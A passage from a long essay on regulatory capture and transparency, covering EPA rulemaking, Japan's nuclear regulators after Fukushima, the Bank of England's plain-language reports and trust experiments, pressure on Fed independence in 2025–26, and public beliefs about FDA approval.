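The gap between industry and public-interest groups was widest before the EPA proposed a rule, when industry made about 120 contacts for each one from a public-interest group. Industry also exchanged 86 written communications per rule with the EPA in response to formal requests for information. Once the EPA published a proposal, industry commented on every rule and public-interest groups on fewer than half. Of the significant changes that followed, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

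These figures are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of capture. The researchers could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and they assumed that every request to weaken a rule came from industry. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes, especially those that favoured public-interest groups. The EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to be bargained down. Scholars generally regard the EPA as resistant to cosy relationships and bribes, so the imbalance probably had more to do with the process than with corrupt staff.

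The usual intermediaries did not make up for it. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, in 32 articles over 19 years, and about 60% of that coverage came after the comment period had closed. Courts had forced the EPA to issue 73% of the rules on time, probably after environmental groups sued, but those suits concerned the rules' deadlines, not their content. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the rules. State regulators were a partial exception, averaging nine contacts per rule before the proposal and mostly asking for more protection where they took a clear position.

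Wagner and colleagues studied who talks to regulators. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models what happens when regulators cannot follow the arguments they hear. In the model, a bank pays for each attempt to find an argument against stricter regulation. A sound bank finds one more often than a weak bank does, so such an argument is some evidence that the bank is sound. But banks keep unfavourable findings to themselves, and even a weak bank will find a favourable argument if it searches long enough.

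In the paper's numerical example, half the banks are sound, and a draw gives a favourable argument 80% of the time for a sound bank and 20% for a weak one. If the regulator accepted any favourable argument, the formulas imply that nearly all sound banks and 94% of weak banks would produce one. A fully competent regulator therefore accepts only fairly complex arguments, which makes the search harder. About 99% of sound banks still succeed, but only 66% of weak ones do. The regulator can then be 60% confident that a bank that produces an acceptable argument is sound, which is just enough to justify leaving it alone.

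A less able regulator cannot tell which of the same complex arguments are good. Admitting this would harm their career, so they approve the bank anyway, even without a bribe or the promise of a job. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simplifying the rules, paying and training regulators better, or protecting regulators' careers. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how often regulators behave this way. They recommend simpler rules for the regulator's sake, but such rules would presumably help the public too.

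Nolan McCarty reached a similar conclusion in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's volume. In his model, even an honest agency depends on the firms it regulates if it lacks enough expertise of its own, and policy moves closer to what those firms want as the subject becomes more complex. If the problem is bad enough, legislators may prefer not to regulate at all.

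Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) puts more weight on public attention. Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan, and found that managers usually got their way when few voters cared. Legislators and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. When an issue became prominent, politicians had more to lose by siding with business, and managers' expertise carried less influence. In Culpepper's account, the public does not need to understand the details as long as enough people are paying attention.

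### Did obscurity cause capture in Japan?

Some of what happened in Japan fits these theories well. The Nuclear Safety Commission depended on operators for the reasoning behind one of its most important decisions. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary investigation, thought regulators accepted this dependence too readily. In a comment that the Cabinet Secretariat later reproduced, he insisted that they could not excuse themselves by claiming they knew less than the operators.

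NISA understood the tsunami danger and still did not act, so ignorance does not explain its failure. Obscurity mattered mainly because it kept residents, local politicians and journalists from understanding the danger, when they might have forced NISA to deal with it. Residents who were already in court could have used the revised tsunami assumptions. So could the governors of prefectures with reactors, whose consent companies customarily seek before restarting them.

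Culpepper's argument also fits only in part, since nuclear power was hardly a quiet issue in Japan. Residents had been suing to stop reactors since the 1970s. In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection records, and by the following spring it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The public followed nuclear safety in general but could not see the decisions that mattered. The attention may have made the regulators more secretive, because admitting that an old plant needed strengthening would have helped the people suing over it.

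Secrecy also did harm when it wasn't meant to help the industry. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States required its plants to prepare equipment and training for a complete loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The investigators thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had shared what it could and demanded similar precautions.

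Obscurity probably did more to prolong the industry's capture of Japan's nuclear regulator than to cause it. NISA was part of METI, lacked expertise and feared lawsuits. All of these gave it reasons to go along with the industry, and openness alone would have removed none of them. Openness would have made the delays harder to sustain, but the evidence can't show how much harder, because Japan changed the regulator's independence, legal powers and openness at the same time after the accident.

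### The accident rating that went from 4 to 7

During the accident, the public also had to make sense of a rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which is meant to tell people quickly how serious a nuclear event is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the scale in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7.

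NISA issued three main ratings for Fukushima in a month:

| Date in 2011 | Rating | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 4 | Reactor 1, on early information |
| 18 March | 5 | Reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately, because of damage to their fuel |
| 12 April | 7 | The whole plant, based on its estimated total release of radioactive material |

Most of the radioactive material escaped in March. The rating reached 7 in April because the authorities had since estimated how much had escaped and started counting the reactors together. But going from 4 to 7 implies roughly a thousandfold increase in severity, so anyone following the news could reasonably have thought that the accident was still getting much worse. The head of France's nuclear regulator had publicly put the accident at level 6 in mid-March, while the Japanese rating was still 4.

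The final rating created another problem, because 7 is the top of the scale. Two Japanese estimates in April put the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity adjusted for the different substances involved. Chernobyl released about 5.2 million, or 8 to 14 times as much. Lower on the scale, accidents that far apart would differ by about one level. But both were rated 7, and many people heard only that Fukushima was now as bad as Chernobyl.

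The rating was also little help to residents deciding what to do. The government ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on the evening of 12 March, when the accident was rated 4. The parliamentary investigation found that only about 20% of residents in the host towns knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation, within 3 kilometres, on the night of 11 March. Some people later fled into areas with higher radiation because nobody had shown them the monitoring data, and a map of that data would have helped them more than a more accurate rating.

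The investigators also criticized the government for announcing numerical limits on radiation doses without explaining what the limits meant for long-term health, how the risk differed for infants or pregnant women, or how people could protect themselves.

The scale caused confusion again in August 2013, when Japan's new regulator rated a leak of contaminated water from a storage tank at Fukushima as level 1, then raised the rating to level 3. The IAEA suggested explaining the safety significance of such leaks in other ways instead of rating each one. The scale was made for separate events, so it was poorly suited to a damaged plant that kept leaking.

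### A regulator that works on camera

The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), opened in September 2012. It is an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, with five commissioners and a large secretariat. The parliamentary investigation had recommended publishing minutes of negotiations with operators and adopting a "no-return rule" to stop staff from going back to the ministries that promoted nuclear power. The cabinet must also report to the Diet every year on the government's response to the investigation, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和２年度 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置（概要資料）*.

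The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) streams its regular meetings and publishes the papers and transcripts. Its *継続的な安全性向上に関する検討チーム第11回会合議事録* (2021), the minutes of a working group on safety improvements, lists everyone who attended, from the chairman and outside professors to mid-level officials. NISA's oral instruction about tsunamis would be much harder to hide under this system, although such openness can't prevent every private conversation. Early in 2013, a senior NRA official gave Japan Atomic Power an unpublished draft report on a possible active fault beneath its Tsuruga plant. The NRA reprimanded and removed him.

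The NRA operated openly, but its inspections were not strong. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the leader of an international review, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, found the inspection rules complex and rigid. Inspectors could not move freely around a plant or respond quickly to problems. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism. In 2020 Japan introduced a new inspection system modelled on the American one, including its colour-coded ratings.

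Someone could watch every broadcast meeting without learning who was responsible for restarting reactors or who had decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. When the NRA found in 2014 that the Sendai plant met the new standards, Tanaka said that it had checked compliance and that he would not call the plant safe. Meanwhile, the government told the public that it would restart reactors whose safety the NRA had confirmed.

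Advisers quoted by JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, called the no-return rule an obstacle to hiring well-qualified staff. Borrowing experts from industry is one alternative, but it creates a different risk. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, reports that the number of staff on loan from private companies has risen significantly since 2012. Some work in licensing, and some come from companies that the NRA regulates or from those companies' contractors. The rules bar them from handling matters that involve their own employer, and CNIC concedes that they are not a particularly high share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. Still, the NRA needs the industry's knowledge, as NISA did. Suzuki's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) lists as one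 of the follow-up investigation's main questions whether regulation has overcome the "safety myth", the old belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan.

### Restarts, scandals and public trust

The NRA has sometimes been tough with operators. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after finding serious security failures there, including broken intruder detectors. It gave these failures a red rating and kept the ban until December 2023. In November 2024 it rejected Japan Atomic Power's application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first rejection under the post-Fukushima standards. Earlier in the review, the NRA had found that the company had rewritten geological data in its documents.

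The security case also exposed a gap in the NRA's openness, because streaming the commissioners' meetings could not reveal what the commissioners did not know. In September 2020, a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The NRA's secretariat learned of it almost at once, but the commissioners did not hear until January 2021. In between, they approved TEPCO's fitness to run the plant.

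In January 2026 Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. It had told the NRA that it was using the simulated ground motion closest to the average of a set of 20, but staff appeared to have chosen the set to get the result they wanted. The NRA halted its review of the plant. A whistleblower with inside knowledge had alerted the NRA the year before. The case largely fits the intermediary view, since no ordinary viewer could have spotted the problem in a public meeting. But the NRA's own experts had not spotted it either before the whistleblower came forward.

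Public opinion has moved in favour of restarting reactors. In *Asahi Shimbun* polls, 38% supported restarts and 47% opposed them in February 2022. A year later, 51% supported them and 42% opposed them, the first majority in favour since the accident. This is poor evidence that people had come to trust the NRA, because the change came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. Someone could also want cheaper electricity while distrusting the NRA, or trust it and still oppose nuclear power.

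By 2025 the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had passed the NRA's safety review and additional security inspections. In a survey that Niigata prefecture published that October, 60% of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The governor still consented, and TEPCO restarted one reactor in January 2026. The NRA's approval had not overcome residents' distrust of TEPCO, though the survey cannot show how many also distrusted the NRA.

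Experiments help explain why open meetings might do little for trust. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave Swedish participants short descriptions of representatives making a decision at a school, then asked how acceptable they found the procedure. The descriptions varied in whether the process was open, closed, or closed with a careful explanation afterwards. Openness could increase acceptance, but so could explaining a decision made in private. An open process did better than a later explanation only when the representatives came close to the ideal of reasoned deliberation.

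This suggests that a short, clear account of why the NRA approved a reactor might earn as much acceptance as hours of video. The broadcasts would help more if viewers could see commissioners weighing objections and changing their minds. But school decisions are low-stakes and easy to follow, and the participants had no reason to think that the decision-makers had failed them before. In another 2014 experiment, de Fine Licht found that people responded less favourably to transparency in policy areas where decisions trade money against human life and well-being, as many nuclear safety decisions do.

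In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran a similar series of three experiments in the Netherlands and in South Korea. People saw government information that was more or less transparent, then rated their trust in the government. The effects were small and sometimes negative in both countries, and the negative effects were much stronger in South Korea. The researchers suggested that cultural attitudes to authority and long-term planning might explain the difference. With only two countries, they could not separate culture from other differences between Dutch and Korean politics, so the results give no firm prediction of how transparency would affect trust in Japan.

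Both sets of experiments measured people's reactions soon after they read something. The main case for publishing the NRA's records holds regardless of those reactions, because a transcript that hardly anyone reads can still let a journalist, a court or a rival expert establish years later what the regulator knew and when. Investigators of NISA had to piece that together after the accident.

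## Central banks that rewrote their reports for the public

For much of its history, the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, avoided explaining its decisions. Around 1930 its deputy governor, Harvey, told an official inquiry that it was "a dangerous thing to start to give reasons". Central banks raise or lower interest rates to influence borrowing and spending, and so how fast prices rise. Since 1997 the Bank has set interest rates without needing ministers' approval, and it aims for a 2% inflation target that the government sets. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

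The Bank of England became far more transparent over a century, but it still gave most of its reasons to specialists and did not become much easier for ordinary people to understand. In *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018) count more than 600 publications in 2016, including 80 speeches, compared with one speech a year a century earlier. An analysis they cite found that, on average, readers needed the reading ability of a university graduate to understand the Bank's recent speeches and reports.

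In November 2017 the Bank tried layered communication, splitting its quarterly Inflation Report into three layers. The top layer gave the interest rate decision with a few icons and was short enough to share on social media. The middle layer, called the Visual Summary, explained the decision in plain English with simple charts. The bottom layer was the full report, which had its own technical summary. Readers who doubted the plain version could check it against the full report, as Busuioc and colleagues think outsiders should be able to.

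### Four versions of one report

The Bank tested its new summary in an experiment, whereas the NRC never found out whether residents understood its colours. Bholat and colleagues ran the experiment in April and May 2018. Some of the researchers worked at the Bank and others at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit. They recruited a sample that resembled the UK population in age, gender, region and income, and randomly gave each person one of four summaries of the February 2018 report. In all, 2,275 people finished the experiment.

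The Bank wrote two of the summaries, the technical one and the Visual Summary, and the researchers wrote the other two. One was the Visual Summary cut to half its length. The other, which they called relatable, was shorter still and explained the decision through prices, pay and jobs. It addressed readers as "you", referred to rising prices instead of inflation, and described what a weaker pound meant for the cost of a holiday abroad.

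Participants then answered five questions about what the Bank tries to do about prices, how fast prices were rising, whether more people were out of work, whether pay would keep up with prices, and what the Bank's interest rate was. Someone guessing at random would get about one right. Two further questions asked them to apply what they had read. The first asked how much a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget to buy the same things next year. The second asked how much someone who earns £100 a day should ask for just to keep up with the cost of living. The researchers accepted £102 to £103 for both.

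| Version | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Average score out of 5 | Correct grocery budget | Correct pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical summary | 879 | 15 | 2.02 | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Visual Summary | 1,069 | 7 | 2.5 | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Shortened | 535 | 6 | 2.6 | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Relatable | 407 | 5 | 2.85 | 58.3% | 40.4% |

Readers scored clearly higher with the Visual Summary than with the technical summary, and higher still with the relatable version. Halving the Visual Summary's length made no significant difference to the main score. About one in eight people got at least four of the five questions right after reading the technical summary, compared with one in four for the Visual Summary and one in three for the relatable version. Even with the relatable version, the average reader got more than two of the five questions wrong. Half of the participants spent 72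 seconds or less reading. People who said they read economic news at least weekly were more likely to say they had understood the summary, but they did no better on the questions.

Trust rose much less than comprehension. When people rated their trust in the information from 0 to 10, only the relatable version scored significantly higher than the technical summary, by 0.30 points. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the gain in comprehension was more than four times as large. Opinions of the Bank itself improved slightly with all three simpler versions, by 0.14 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That question asked how the summary had changed people's opinion, and the average answer was close to "about the same". An earlier, smaller study by Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist, and Michael McMahon found a significant improvement among economics students but not among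 the general public.

The experiment has at least two weaknesses. About 78% of the people who started with the technical summary finished, compared with 86% for the relatable version. If those who gave up were mostly struggling, the stronger readers of the technical summary were left, and the true gap is wider than the table suggests. The wording of the questions was also closer to the simpler texts than to the technical one, which would exaggerate the gap. The researchers reply that the relatable version also beat the Visual Summary, which used similar everyday language.

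The grocery result was the most striking in the study, but some readers may simply have recognised the sum from the text. The relatable version explained 2% inflation by showing how much it would add to the price of a £100 basket of goods, and the question was also about a £100 grocery bill. The gain was about half as large on the pay question, which was less similar to the example in the text.

The researchers tested each fact separately, so a reader could get full marks without seeing how the facts led to a decision on interest rates. They also changed several things at once in the relatable version, which makes it hard to tell what helped. The interactive chart that let people look up unemployment in their own region probably did little, because only about 10% of them used it.

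### Hard ideas in easy words

Organisations that want to write more plainly often use readability formulas, which measure the length of words and sentences. Such a formula would rate "the Bank sold gilts to shrink its books" as easy to read, although few people know that gilts are government bonds or why a central bank would want to own fewer of them. *Getting through* (McMahon and Naylor, 2023) distinguishes semantic complexity, the difficulty of the wording, from conceptual complexity, the difficulty of the ideas.

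In a randomized experiment, 1,859 members of the public read hypothetical central bank reports that varied in how hard their ideas and wording were. Harder ideas reduced how much people understood, how much they thought they understood, and how much they trusted the central bank. Harder wording had little or no effect on any of these. The results were the same even for highly educated participants who had studied economics at university.

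McMahon and Naylor measured conceptual complexity in real documents with an index built from a dictionary of economic and financial jargon. The index accounts for how much jargon a text uses, how varied it is and how many technical topics the text covers. When they applied it to the Bank's quarterly publications, they found that the wording had become simpler over the years, so the Bank would have seemed to be succeeding by the usual readability scores. But the ideas had not become simpler, and in some publications they had become harder.

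This helps explain why the shortened summary had so little effect in the earlier experiment. It had fewer words but much the same ideas as the Visual Summary, while the relatable version replaced some of those ideas with familiar ones.

Simplifying ideas, rather than just words, risks misleading readers. An average price rise of 2% does not mean that every household's groceries will cost 2% more. The researchers knew this, so they told participants to answer the grocery question from what they had read. But a real family that budgeted £102 for groceries could be well short if food prices were rising faster than other prices.

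### Admitting that a forecast may be wrong

Economic forecasts are often wrong, and officials may fear that admitting this in advance will reduce public trust in them. From 1996, the Bank of England drew its inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose widening shaded bands show the range of likely outcomes. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping the charts, partly because the public paid them little attention.

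In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether people lose trust in facts and their sources when told how uncertain the facts are. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total. Participants read a fact or statistic on a subject such as immigration or global warming, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.

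A central bank can therefore probably publish a range without losing much trust, and "between 1.5% and 3%" would be better than a vague remark that the outlook is uncertain. But the experiments mainly tested reactions to uncertainty about the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. The experiments also measured trust before anyone could learn whether the figure was right.

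The greater harm to a forecaster may come later, when a confident prediction fails. In a 2022 trial by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, participants heard either a confident or an openly uncertain announcement about a Covid-19 vaccine, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Those who had heard the confident announcement reacted worse. A vaccine is much more personal than an inflation forecast, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a bank that publishes a forecast every quarter will have to explain many misses.

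### People who never read the report

Bholat and colleagues paid their participants to read, an incentive voters don't have. In 2018 the Bank's website was the 6,035th most visited in the UK, while the BBC, the Guardian and the Daily Mail were all in the top 100. On the Bank's site itself, the technical summary got 40% more page views than the Visual Summary in February 2018. Most of the public learn about interest rates from journalists, who choose what to explain and how. The researchers suggested testing newspapers' accounts of the report against the Bank's own, which would show how much of its careful wording newspapers keep.

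Ignoring a central bank can also be sensible. When inflation is low, a household gains almost nothing from knowing whether it will be 1.5% or 2% next year. That reason was much weaker by August 2022, when British inflation was close to 10%, but McMahon and Naylor note that fewer than 20% of the public then expected it to be at the 2% target in five years. Some of the others may never have heard of the target, and clearer writing would help them, but it would not help any who knew the target and doubted that the Bank would hit it.

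Financial markets follow the Bank much more closely. Professional forecasters' expectations for inflation three years ahead stayed near 2% in 2022. So the Bank's best-informed audience includes firms with a lot of money at stake in its decisions, an imbalance a little like the one Wagner and colleagues found at the EPA. This doesn't show that those firms steer interest rates, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. The experiments provide evidence on the legitimacy claim but almost none on capture.

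The Bank has also sought the public's views. In 2018 it announced citizens' councils around the country, and in the year to February 2026 its panels involved 605 people, according to the Bank of England's *Your voice 2026* (2026). A further 101 charities took part in discussions with its policymakers. Panel members tell officials how people are coping with prices and borrowing costs, which averages can hide. Of the three sources of legitimacy, the Bank depends mostly on its results, and the panels add a little public input. Panel members do not vote on interest rates, however, and the Bank itself produced the published account of how it used what they said.

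Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, predicted in 2018 that central banks would keep trying to reach the general public and would mostly fail. In *Central Bank Communication with the General Public: Promise or False Hope?* (2024), a survey of the research, he and three co-authors were a little more hopeful. They saw some promise in efforts to inform people better, but many obstacles. By then there was good evidence that people could learn something from a clear text if they read it, but it was still much harder to get them to read it and remember what they learned.

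### Satisfaction and inflation

Every quarter a polling firm asks people in Britain how satisfied they are with the way the Bank sets interest rates to control inflation. The net score is the percentage who are satisfied minus the percentage who are dissatisfied. In August 2018, nine months after the layered report appeared, the Bank of England (2018) recorded a score of +28%. Later surveys tell a less happy story:

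| Survey | Net satisfaction |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | +28% |
| February 2021 | +25% |
| August 2021 | +18% |
| August 2023 | -21% |
| May 2025 | +6% |
| August 2025 | +2% |
| November 2025 | -1% |
| February 2026 | +2% |
| May 2026 | -2% |

The two scores for 2021 come from the Bank of England (2021), and FXStreet's *BoE Survey* (2023) reported the -21% as a record low. The Bank of England (2025) published the figures for May and August 2025, ShareCompare (2025) reported November's, and the Bank of England (2026) gave the last two. The 2018 survey isn't strictly comparable with the rest, because in-person interviews stopped in 2020 and the survey moved online. A different firm, Savanta, carried out the August 2026 survey for the Bank of England (2026), so later scores may not be strictly comparable either.

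Between February 2021 and August 2023 the score fell by 46 points. The Bank published plain-language summaries throughout, so its explanations had not become much worse, but prices and interest rates had risen sharply. Inflation rose from 0.4% in February 2021 to 11.1% in October 2022 and was still 6.7% in August 2023. By then the Bank had raised its rate to 5.25% to bring inflation down, which made mortgages more expensive. In that month's survey, 40% of people said lower rates would be best for the economy, the highest share since 2008.

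The 0.30-point gain in trust from the relatable summary looks small next to a swing like that, although the two are measured on different scales, and nobody can say how far satisfaction would have fallen if the Bank had kept writing only for graduates. But the layered report clearly did not protect the Bank when its results were bad. This also counts against a simple version of the legitimacy claim, that an institution should become more widely accepted as it becomes easier to understand.

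Satisfaction has not recovered as inflation has fallen. Inflation was 3.2% in both August 2021 and November 2025, but the score fell from +18% to -1% between those dates. One likely reason is that prices stay high after inflation falls. The Bank's target is for prices to rise by 2% a year, so even when it succeeds after a burst of inflation, groceries keep getting more expensive, only more slowly. People who think the Bank's job is to bring prices back down will see this as failure. The first question in the 2018 experiment tested for that misunderstanding.

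People also judge the Bank's results by what they think inflation is. In August 2025 the median guess was 4.8%, when the official rate was 3.8%. In May 2026 the median guess was 5%. If the Bank could correct such beliefs, better understanding might indirectly improve its standing. But shoppers who notice the prices that have risen most may not believe a correction.

The May 2026 survey shows how people can share an institution's aim without accepting its methods. 78% of respondents thought faster price rises would weaken the economy, and 4% thought they would strengthen it. Yet only 12% thought higher interest rates would be best for the economy, while 38% wanted lower ones. Some may have thought, as some economists do, that higher rates are a poor remedy for expensive oil. Many others probably did not connect interest rates with price rises. The Bank raised its rate again in November 2026,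 and the title of its announcement, the Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026), states the decision clearly. But the decision was already the easy part to understand in 2018, when readers of all four summaries did about equally well on the interest rate question. The link between the decision and the price of food is harder to explain, and nobody tested whether readers understood it.

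Results are also an imperfect guide to how well a central bank is doing its job. The Irish Times' *UK inflation rose to 3.1% in August* (2026) reported that petrol prices were the main cause of that month's increase, with household energy bills also contributing. The Bank controls neither, so a public that judges it by inflation alone will blame it for oil shocks and praise it when energy is cheap. People most need an explanation when such shocks raise inflation, so that they can tell bad luck from bad policy, but that is also when they are angry and the Bank has an obvious interest in blaming bad luck.

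### Who would set interest rates instead

DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, suspected that many Americans who favoured reducing the independence of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) had never considered who would make its decisions instead. Neither party was explaining this in the 2024 presidential campaign, although Donald Trump was criticising the Fed's leadership and several Democratic legislators were demanding lower interest rates.

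The survey experiment took place two weeks after Joe Biden left the race, when either Trump or Kamala Harris could plausibly win. Telling some participants that a less independent Fed would give the president more influence over interest rates reduced their support for curtailing its independence by up to 40% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift that large would move someone from the middle of the sample to a position more protective of the Fed than that of about two thirds of participants.

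Participants needed to learn only one fact, about who would gain power, and no economics. Part of the effect may have come from making the question clearer, since people who had heard only the word "independence" could have had almost any alternative in mind. DiGiuseppe and colleagues regard this clarification as a strength, because an answer means little if people don't know what they are choosing between.

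The effect also depended on party. The information about presidential power raised support for independence by less among participants who were told that their own party's candidate was likely to win. When the researchers went back to some of the same people after the election, Democrats had become more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans less supportive. Once people understood who would gain the power, some were happy for their own side to have it. An institution can therefore become more contested as the public comes to understand it better.

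In *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) analysed 5,532 responses to a survey of Americans on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. About 17% of respondents thought the Fed leaned towards the Democrats, 25% thought it leaned towards the Republicans, and the rest saw it as neutral. The share who thought it leaned Republican had been only 15% the previous April. The Fed had not switched sides between the two surveys, but by the second one the presidency was about to change hands.

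People who thought the Fed favoured the opposing party trusted it less and considered it less independent, even after accounting for which party they supported. In 2025, Carola Binder and two co-authors also documented partisan differences in trust in the Fed. In the study by Kuang and colleagues, however, both Democrats and Republicans trusted the Fed more than independents did, and the two parties hardly differed in how independent they thought it was. Republicans who believed the Fed was on their side rated some aspects of its independence lower, and the researchers suggest they may not have minded it being less independent.

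The experiment then randomly divided people into a control group and three groups that each read a short text. One text described how the Fed is organised. It explained that the president nominates the members of the Fed's Board of Governors and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, longer than any president can serve, and that the committee that sets interest rates includes both Republicans and Democrats. Another text presented high employment and stable prices as goals that benefit everyone. The third described how inflation reached 9% in 2022 and fell to about 3% after the Fed raised rates quickly. Everyone then read the same summary of the Fed's latest decision.

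Kuang and colleagues found that such information significantly increased trust in the Fed and made people less likely to see it as biased. People also gave more weight to the Fed's message when they revised their economic forecasts. The researchers contacted participants again a week later, and about 70% responded, which makes this a better test than a single survey. But a week is a short follow-up, and the texts were partly advocacy. The text on inflation credited the Fed with bringing inflation down and left out the common criticism that the Fed had started raising rates too late.

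The text on the Fed's structure said that long terms help protect governors from political pressure. That was a fair description of the law, but it would soon be unclear whether the law would hold.

### Pressure on the Fed in 2025 and 2026

The February 2025 order that brought the NRC's draft rules under White House review also applied to the Fed's supervision of banks, but exempted its decisions on interest rates. In April, Trump said the removal of the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, could not come fast enough. Share prices and the dollar fell, and within days Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. The following month, the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two labour agencies while their legal challenges continued, but described the Fed as a special case.

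In August 2025 Trump announced he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which Cook denied. No president had removed a governor before. A federal judge blocked the dismissal, and the Supreme Court left Cook in office while it considered the case. In September Stephen Miran joined the Fed's board while on leave from his White House post as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him in the usual way, and the short text on the Fed's structure would still have been accurate, but readers would have learned very little from it about how close the board and the White House had become.

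In January 2026, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Fed and threatened a criminal indictment over testimony to the Senate about building renovations. He told the public in a short video that this was a pretext and that the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that handles Fed nominations, said he would oppose any nominee until the matter was resolved. At the end of the month, Trump named Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, as his choice to succeed Powell, whose term as chair was due to end in May.

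Public support for independence was not clearly decisive at any point in these events. The visible resistance came from investors, judges and a senator. They relied on market prices, a statute that allows a president to remove governors only for cause, and the Senate's power over appointments. Tillis had already announced that he would not run for re-election, so he probably did not act out of fear of voters. Public opinion may have made other politicians more cautious, but no one has shown that it did.

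DiGiuseppe and colleagues expected public opinion to matter because a democratic government would need popular backing to change the law that makes a central bank independent. Trump mainly tried to replace the people who ran the Fed rather than change the law, and voters have no direct say in that. There were precedents in Turkey, where President Erdoğan fired three central bank governors in less than two years, and in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government publicly attacked the governor and packed the bank's board with loyalists.

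Pressure of this kind is easy to see. Hardly anyone can judge whether a quarter-point rise in interest rates is right, but most people can understand that a president has tried to fire a governor. The 2024 experiment suggests that telling the public who would gain the power is an effective way to build support for an independent body, at least among people who distrust whoever would gain it. This works best as a warning before the change, when a legislature or a court can still act.

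## The US Food and Drug Administration and what people think approval means

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018) explains. The company submits its trial results, and FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists spend up to a year examining them. Their reviews typically run to hundreds of pages, but most patients learn only that the FDA approved the drug. That message is much simpler than a reactor rating or an inflation forecast, and people can act on it without knowing anything about clinical trials.

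The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, co-author of the strict test for capture, argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's authority rests on both its legal powers and its reputation. Rejecting a drug costs a company money and disappoints patients, so the agency needs people to believe it has good reasons. Its most famous refusal began in 1960, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly held up an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

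In Carpenter's account, the FDA's audiences, including legislators, drug companies, scientists, doctors and patients, want different things from it. Scientists look at the quality of its analysis, while people with a fatal disease may care most about speed. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency later created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence if it keeps testing whether patients benefit.

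The evidence behind the word "approved" has changed over time. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of approvals in 1995–1997 rested on at least two main trials, but only about half did in 2015–2017. The FDA has never required a minimum size of benefit or a comparison with existing treatments. It often accepts surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory or scan results meant to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. Most have little or no proven connection to either outcome.

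### What people read into approval

In 2011 two Dartmouth physicians, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, published a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) reported that 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. A quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong and could lead people to take a drug they would otherwise refuse.

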